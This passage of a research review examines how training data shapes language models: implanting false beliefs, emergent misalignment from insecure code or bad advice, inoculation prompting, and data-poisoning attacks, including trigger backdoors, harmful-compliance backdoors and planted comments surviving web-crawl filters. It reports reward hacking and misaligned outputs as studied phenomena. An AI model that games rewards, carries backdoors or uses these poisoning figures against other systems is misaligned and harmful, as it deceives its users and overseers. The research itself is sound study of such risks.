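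The comparison alone does not prove that the links caused the firmness. A famous scientist has more known neighbours, but writers also mention the scientist's main discovery more often. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that is more direct. When they trained models to keep an answer stable across different contexts, newly learned facts were about 30% less brittle than with other training methods.

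### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a model learns a claim together with its links, training on the claim should also change related beliefs that the documents never mention. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a test of this on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The author trained them on synthetic documents for three egregious claims, then used a probe to estimate how true each model considered other statements, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each claim had 20 statements that it made more likely. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science lessons in 2025. Another 20 statements contradicted the first 20, and a final 20 were unrelated.

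| Claim | Parameters | Change in the claim | Change in its consequences | Change in their opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| False baking instructions | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
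| Results in mathematics depend on location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Ratings of the consequences moved in the expected direction in all three smaller models but in only one of the larger ones. The smaller models were also less precise, because their ratings of unrelated statements shifted too. The rating of the claim about the dwarf planet had little room to rise, since it was already 0.94 and 0.85 before training.

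Ratings rose most for the consequences that the models had rated least likely. The post interprets this as a sign that extreme beliefs are not stable. The pattern would also be expected on a scale capped at 1, because a statement that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1.

Training on the false claims also weakened the general distinction between true and false statements. In the larger model, the average gap between obvious truths and obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The gap did not change after training on ordinary conversations, but it fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems, which contained no false claims, so an abrupt change of subject may explain some of the decline. These results are preliminary because they come from two small models and only 20 statements per group.

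*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a newer experiment that found a more specific side effect. Researchers trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They then asked the models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real, and the trained models gave them 34%. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Training on confident documents about things that do not exist apparently taught the models that an unfamiliar name is probably real.

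The same experiment supports the earlier finding that implanted claims can resemble knowledge inside the model. The researchers used a technique that translates activations in a model's middle layers into words, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten strongest. Just after a false claim, the original model averaged 0.534 of these words, compared with 0.006 for models trained on documents about that claim and 0.324 for models trained on documents about a different claim. The researchers also report that most of the egregious claims were hard to implant.

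### Overriding an existing association

A model can pass the tests of belief depth and still fail to apply the belief in later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) showed this for behaviour by studying reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn a reward without doing the work. Models that learn to do this can become more willing to deceive or harm people in unrelated situations, perhaps because they already associate cheating with bad character. Using a system prompt during training that calls the hacking acceptable can prevent this.

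The researchers tried to achieve the same thing in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents. These presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair weaknesses. After the training, the model described reward hacking more favourably, applied the idea in related tasks, defended it in debates and approved more of its own hacked solutions.

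Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded the model for cheating. They combined ten measures of misbehaviour into a score from 0 to 1. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37–0.55, while those that had learned to cheat without the documents scored 0.25–0.36. The documents apparently increased misbehaviour, whereas the system prompt still prevented it in models that had not seen them. Models trained on the documents had already misbehaved more on one misbehaviour test before learning to cheat, but the gap in scores remained when the researchers excluded that test.

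The researchers suggest that the documents, which were meant to break the link between reward hacking and misbehaviour, strengthened it instead. The same method worked when it did not have to replace an existing link. In another experiment, the documents connected reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions.

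## How consistent examples change a model's character

The models that Jose and Stastny rewarded for cheating on coding tests also misbehaved in other ways. Examples of one narrow kind of behavior can change how a model behaves in other situations, even when they contain no false claims about the world.

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A "misaligned" answer here is roughly one that shows malice or encourages illegal or unethical acts.

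Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the original tests. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and it mattered that the assistant had supplied it unasked.

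Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any field made the model misaligned on a set of 44 mostly unrelated prompts, while correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the bad advice wasn't just undoing earlier safety training.

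The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model, the data and the judge. Wu and colleagues tested three small Llama models that other researchers had trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and found that 8.9% to 17.4% of the answers were misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 45% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on bad career advice.

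### Guessing at the author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain these results by proposing that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They expect a training example to make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. A programmer who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so examples of such code should make the assistant more malicious in general.

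Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of this account. Take two possible authors, a harmful one and an ordinary assistant. After n examples,

odds of the harmful author = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ,

where the likelihood ratio LRᵢ is the probability that the harmful author would write example i, divided by the probability that the ordinary assistant would.

Suppose the harmful author is only 1.2 times as likely as the other author to write each of 50 examples. One such example is almost no evidence, but together they multiply the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for the harmful author would become about 9 to 1. If 25 of the examples favor the harmful author by this ratio and 25 favor the other author by the same ratio, the odds don't change. If 40 favor the harmful author and 10 favor the other, the odds rise by a factor of about 240. Examples that both authors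 are equally likely to write make no difference, however many there are.

On this account, consistency matters because a single guess about the author can explain many examples, even if they don't repeat a claim or share a topic.

The formula assumes that one author wrote everything, which is reasonable for an assistant's replies but not for a web corpus with many authors. Gradient training also doesn't calculate likelihood ratios, and an example has less effect once the model assigns it a high probability. The examples also aren't independent, because a model that has learned to give bad career advice can predict more of it without any further assumption about malice.

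The closest quantitative test used examples in a prompt, which leave the model's parameters unchanged. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. The log odds followed

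b + γ × N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, and γ and α are constants fitted to the data. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona, which shifted the log odds by a further amount, as a change in the prior would. Predictions from the full formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data that they had left out of the fit.

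So the evidence accumulates, but each new example adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5 (an illustrative value), 50 examples would count as about seven, and a ratio of 1.2 per example would multiply the odds by 3.6 instead of 9,100.

### Personas inside the model

Models' internal activations provide some evidence for the account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. They propose that training strengthens such features because they make the bad advice more predictable, and that this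 also brings out the character's other traits.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million pretraining documents for text linked to similar features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Post-training therefore seems to draw on characters the model learned in pretraining.

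Other results fit less well with the idea that the model has only switched personas, because such a model should still be able to play other characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning also erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart. When the fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and their answers were less consistent from one attempt to the next.

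The outcome also depends on which parameters training updates. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when training updated the whole model, how far a trait spread to other domains was steadily related to how well the model had learned it in the training domain, and this relationship hardly varied with model family or size. But when training updated only the last three layers, a model could learn the narrow behaviour without unsafe behaviour spreading to other domains. Since the examples can be the same in both cases, what they imply about their author can't fully explain whether a trait spreads.

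### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

If contrary examples cancel out, adding good advice to bad advice should prevent broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping the total at 6,000 examples and varying the share of harmful ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code the harmful share had to reach 75%. When only 5% of the examples were harmful, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. The odds formula would predict such a hidden change, because the odds of an unlikely persona can rise a hundredfold and still be too low to affect the answers.

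Paulo and colleagues varied the amount of bad advice without adding any good advice. Training on a random 5% of their career examples (about 295) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. When Wang and colleagues mixed about the same number of harmful examples with 5,700 good ones, making the harmful share 5%, they found no misalignment. The models, subjects and judges differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the number of harmful examples mattered less than whether other examples contradicted them.

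Examples of bad advice also differ in how much they influence a model. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient that would make the model's answers more misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the examples they selected. The most influential examples also varied between models, so a developer can't rely on one model to find the most influential examples for another.

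One of their results doesn't fit the formula. Removing the least influential 20% of the bad advice raised misalignment from about 45% to almost 55%. If every piece of bad advice is evidence for the harmful author, removing some of it should never make that author more likely. The removed examples might have been slight evidence against the harmful author, but models trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned. Perhaps the effect of training depends on something closer to the average strength of the examples than to their total.

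Diluting harmful data with harmless data of a different kind can hide the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and, in another experiment, mixed fish recipes that contained poison with normal recipes. They tested GPT-4o on ordinary questions and on versions that resembled the harmful examples, such as questions that asked for the answer as a Python string or were set on a fishing trip.

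| Training data | Harmful share | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and ordinary conversations | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code and ordinary conversations | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Poisonous fish recipes and normal recipes | 20% | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |

The persona account can explain this if it allows for authors who behave differently in different situations. An ordinary conversation is evidence against an assistant that is always malicious, but not against one that is malicious only when writing code. In the mixtures of secure and insecure code, however, both kinds of example came from the same context, so the model had no obvious way to separate them.

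Training on the harmless data afterwards worked better. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code only 0.41% of the time. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers to their standard questions with 120 examples of secure code, though they did not use prompts designed to resemble the training data.

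### Harmless facts about one person

A set of examples can imply a harmful character even if no single example is harmful. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, including an answer that named Wagner as the assistant's favourite composer. They added the same unusual formatting instruction to each of these questions, then mixed the 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones, so they made up less than 3% of the data.

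After training, GPT-4.1 still identified itself as ChatGPT in ordinary conversations. When a prompt included the formatting instruction, the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on this dataset gave their name as Hitler in 31% of responses with that instruction, and 11% of their answers to the usual test questions were misaligned.

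Many people like Wagner, so that answer does little to identify the speaker. But if each answer fitted one person in three, and the answers were independent, 20 of them would fit only one person in about 3.5 billion. Real biographical details are not independent, but together they can still quickly narrow down who the speaker could be. No single person would fit 90 answers taken from 90 different biographies, even though those answers would be just as harmless and just as frequent.

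The implied character need not be a particular person. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A writer from that period would plausibly do both.

It is sometimes unclear what character the examples suggest. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, but training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model associated the odd tastes with malice. It might also have learned to be contrary, and a contrary character would have many chances to say something objectionable in answering some of the test questions.

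### The same examples with an explanation

The persona account predicts that an example has less effect if the prompt explains it. An ordinary assistant rarely writes insecure code unasked but may well do so on request, so the request brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. This would explain why Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for insecure code for legitimate reasons, caused no broad misalignment on the original tests.

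In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction that calls for the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove it when they test the model. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular taste. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less general misalignment. A specific description of the code's flaws also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that left out the flaws did not.

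The simplest experiment shows how much an explanation can change the effect of frequency. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated questions, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the even split in the training data. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half and left the French half unchanged, the model reliably answered in French, although Spanish still made up half of the training answers.

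For an inoculation prompt to work, the model also has to know what the prompt implies. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. An inoculation prompt that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts work better when they elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training.

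Tan and colleagues explain their results by how surprising an answer is to the model. A prompt that makes the answer more predictable lowers its loss, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This is compatible with the persona account, because a prompt that gives an ordinary assistant a reason for an answer also makes that answer less surprising. The experiments do not show which explanation better describes the mechanism.

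Another possibility is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees something like the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found a good deal of evidence for this. They trained ten models on the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of them gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of responses, but with it the rate was nearly 100%, far above the 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and models trained with it gave Hitler's name only when the test prompt was very similar to it.

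The original control experiment had a similar weakness. When the test questions resembled requests for teaching materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it put the model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor, so it doesn't seem to be the main factor.

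*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests more directly how a role's closeness to how the model responds by default affects the spread of a behaviour. It first trained a model to respond under a role prompt, such as one for a competitor, much as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under that prompt. Without the first stage, the hacking stayed largely within the role, scoring 34.6 points on a measure of narrowness. The hacking was much less confined to the role when the first stage was included, and the score was only 2.0. So an explanation in the prompt may limit the spread partly by making the training context seem unlike the model's usual one.

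### Reactions that express one belief

Consistent examples can also change a model's character without making it malicious. Wu and colleagues used reactions to everyday events to instill beliefs of being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these beliefs. For each belief, they trained ten open models on about 343 reactions, at most 1.2% of which contained words that named the belief.

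Each test question had six possible replies, one for each belief. On subjects outside the training, the share of replies that expressed the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect. The belief also spread when the researchers trained on only the half of the sentences from which it was hardest to infer.

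The training changed behaviour too. Models trained to sound incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to sound capable, on factual questions that both answered correctly when they had to choose an answer. "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 incapable replies. Models trained to sound worthless were less likely to state their own needs. Almost none of the models' answers were misaligned in the sense used for insecure code.

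Wu and colleagues also replaced some of the replies with either neutral replies or replies from competing beliefs. The competing replies reduced the target belief's advantage by 6.2 percentage points more than the neutral ones did. The odds formula predicts this direction, because both replacements remove evidence for the target character, but competing replies also add evidence for another. However, the measure subtracts any shift towards the competing beliefs, so training on those beliefs would lower it whether or not the formula is right.

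The effect also depended on whose reactions the sentences appeared to be. In one Llama model, the belief's share rose by 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, by 16.5 when they were another person's reported thoughts, and by 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Under the persona account, reported thoughts should have a weaker effect because they provide less information about the assistant, but even the worksheet examples had about half the effect of the model's own replies.

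### Answers that contradict what a model knows

False answers can suggest a dishonest author even when their subject is harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five grades of wrongness. In trivia, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers the model gave to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the training answers were less plausible to the original model.

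After training, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still assigned more probability to the correct answer in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict causes the misalignment. The persona account offers a similar explanation. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid may be confused, but someone who says it is floating in the sea is probably lying or joking.

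Wang and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with subtly wrong advice causing slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their grading may account for some of the difference, because they classed satirical or absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then compared two ways of teaching the same false fact. They generated the training answers by either instructing a model to assert the falsehood or giving it a coherent story about a world in which the falsehood was true. They then trained on the questions and answers alone, without the instruction or story. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Misalignment was also greater the more strongly an internal probe still favoured the true fact over the false one after training.

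This is a second effect of the kind of context that made implanted facts more durable in *Believe It or Not*. A model that has learned to treat a claim as true can repeat it without imitating a liar. The data's persona features did not predict this difference, though, since both false versions had similar links to traits such as dishonesty. A safety classifier also flagged at most 2.2% of examples in any false dataset.

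A change of character can also affect what a model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character usually changed its internal representation of truth very little, but that emergent misalignment changed it well beyond the subject of the harmful data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found signs of such a change, but also signs that misaligned models still know the right answers. As the training answers became more wrong, truth probes distinguished them from correct answers less reliably, even though the models still preferred the correct answers in multiple-choice tests.

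The experiments used a lightweight form of fine-tuning on questions and answers, not synthetic documents. It is therefore unclear whether training on synthetic documents that fail to implant a false belief would also make a model misaligned.

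## How many documents it takes to poison a model

The researchers in these experiments chose every fine-tuning example. Outsiders can rarely do this, but they can publish text on the web, where developers gather most of their pretraining data. Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change what a model learns. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attack needs as a share of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, poisoning gets harder as training sets grow, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens for the attacker to supply. Poisoning gets easier if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, since a larger training set takes in more of the web and the attacker needs no more documents than before.

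Planting a backdoor takes a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents. The evidence on contested claims is more limited, but the number needed to plant one seems to depend on how much competing text is in the training data.

### Backdoors and the constant count

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to distinguish between the two possibilities. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data and ran every combination three times.

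The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

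The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The outcome was nearly the same for both models, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text between those documents.

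In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a less destructive backdoor. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. But when many poisoned examples fell in the same training step, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several separate updates.

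In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. The data also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal. These refusals did not stop the models from learning to comply when the trigger was present, because the trigger distinguished the two kinds of request.

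Backdoors can fade with further training on clean text. Once the language switch worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed other backdoors through supervised finetuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In one of its designs, the backdoor worked in 0.8% of tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model after pretraining and in 4.8% at the end, with a range of 0.2% to 7.4%. Models without poison never showed the behaviour. So post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor, though this one was weak throughout.

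The number of documents needed may also stop being constant in much larger corpora. In the 13-billion-parameter model's data, 250 documents amount to one every billion tokens. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, the size used for some of the K2-Horizon models, they would amount to one every 88 billion. Chang and colleagues' rough estimate for facts is that a model loses everything it gained from a mention after about 100 billion tokens, which is close to that spacing. The estimate doesn't show that 250 documents would fail in such a corpus, but Souly and colleagues didn't test one that large. Their largest was about one-eightieth the size.

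### Why a trigger differs from a contested claim

Frequency matching offers a simple explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. A prediction depends on the planted text's share of documents with the same context, not its share of the whole corpus. If a trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, planted text follows it 100% of the time, whether the corpus contains a billion tokens or a trillion. An attacker only needs to plant enough examples for the model to learn the connection.

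When a claim is contested, the training data also contains text opposing it, and the amount of that text usually grows with the corpus. Suppose the true version of a claim takes up one token in every 100,000. That is 120,000 tokens in the 12 billion used for Souly and colleagues' smallest model and 2.6 million in the 260 billion used for their largest. If an attacker added 420,000 tokens of the false version, it would make up 78% of the text about the claim in the first corpus and 14% in the second. To keep the share at 78%, the attacker would need about 22 times as much false text for the larger corpus.

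A gibberish backdoor is also unusually easy to learn. The model needs to store only one rule, to produce gibberish after the trigger, rather than hundreds of separate facts, and that rule lowers the loss on several hundred tokens in every poisoned document. Gu and colleagues' capacity argument therefore implies that a model would learn such a backdoor at a far lower frequency than it needs to learn a person's birthplace.

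If this explanation is right, poisoned documents without a trigger should have a weaker effect, and it should take more of them to poison a model when the training data contains more opposing text.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poisoned training data could plant preferences and false facts in a model. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, then applied supervised finetuning and preference tuning. The poison consisted of invented conversations about 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The assistant in these conversations always took the side the researchers had chosen, which was the wrong one for the factual comparisons. After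 finetuning and preference tuning, the models favoured the chosen side more often than unpoisoned models did on new questions about the same pairs.

So planted claims can survive post-training without a trigger. But a gibberish backdoor in the same study worked at as little as 0.001%, a hundredth of the 0.1% used for these claims. The smaller figure is sometimes quoted for poisoning in general, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only on the backdoor and never tried less than 0.1% for beliefs. If the hundred comparisons shared the poison equally, each had about a million tokens, which is at the lower end of the 1 to 5 million at which implanted facts took hold in *Believe It or Not*.

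Attacks that used a trigger could also fail. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not make them less safe after post-training, although the trigger did make their answers degenerate.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens, and each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. A larger model with a lower share of poison could therefore be trained on about as much poison as a smaller model with a higher share. The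 table pairs such cases and gives each shift as the percentage-point increase in how often the model assigned the planted preference a higher probability than the reverse.

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in the base model | Shift after supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
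| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

In the base models, the number of poisoned documents predicts the shift better than their share of the training data does. The shifts within each pair are fairly similar, even though the share differs tenfold. With the share held at 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

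This counts against the idea that only backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the growing amount of clean text. There may also have been little text opposing the preferences. Unpoisoned models chose the favoured company only 52% to 55% of the time, so ordinary web text doesn't seem to favour any answer strongly. A claim that thousands of documents contradict could behave differently. When Churina and colleagues continued pretraining on contested facts, the models' answers followed the share of documents that were false, although the number of false documents changed with the share. The amount of competing text may matter more than whether the poison has a trigger.

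Supervised finetuning removed most of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The differences between doses also shrank. Poison written as plain text, without speaker labels, left no measurable preference in the largest model after finetuning. Zhang and colleagues found persistent effects in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they used different comparisons and post-training data, so it is unclear which result better predicts how a commercial assistant would behave.

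Medical misinformation is a harder case for an attacker because accurate medical text is plentiful. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the poison was one million of 100 billion tokens, in about 2,000 articles, and raised harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The researchers had first tried larger doses, which also made harmful answers more common on medical subjects that the poison did not cover.

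These effects are much smaller than that of a backdoor that turns nearly every answer into gibberish, as one would expect if accurate text still determines most answers. Poison also makes up a larger share of the text on its subject than of the whole corpus. If accurate text on the targeted subject took up 0.01% of the corpus, poison at 0.001% would make up about 9% of the text on that subject.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate holds only if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough. In a corpus of fixed size, lowering the share also lowers the number, so a threshold found that way can't show which one matters.

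| Study | What the poison taught | Smallest effective amount tested | How to read the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens | A count, tested across corpus sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001%, or 1 million tokens | Reported as a share, in one corpus size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences and false facts | 0.1%, or 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons | Reported as a share, with no lower dose tested |
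| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | 0.001%, or 1 million tokens | Reported as a share |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferences between companies | 0.001%, or 26,000 to 520,000 tokens | Reported as a share, but base models follow the count more closely |

### From public comments to training data

Poison only matters if it reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment on an ordinary web page would do so. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything on real sites. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with these comments passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. The chance that a planted comment reaches the final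 corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% per page. Online advertisements, which the researchers also considered, almost never got through, because their text does not appear in the archived pages.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data pool. But the figure is a probability for each page, not a share of tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words. If a comment takes up 50 tokens on a page of 1,000, even a campaign that reached every eligible page would supply only about 0.0065% of the corpus's tokens. This is between the two lower doses in their training experiments. At those doses, the base models shifted clearly, but the larger finetuned models moved by only a few points.

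The training experiments varied repetition but not consistency. Each planted preference came from 40 short texts, which the researchers repeated as often as the dose required. The texts gave different reasons, such as safety or cost, but all favoured the same company. A comparison with contradictory texts at the same dose would show whether agreement among the texts strengthens the preference.

### State media

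Governments can produce far more coordinated text than anonymous commenters can, and may influence models unintentionally. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, which is 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. This higher rate is closer to the share that matters for frequency matching, because a question about a leader resembles those documents more than it resembles Chinese text in general.

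Commercial models were evidently trained on some of this text. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they produced the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from general web text. Messing, one of the researchers, later found much higher rates in newer models.

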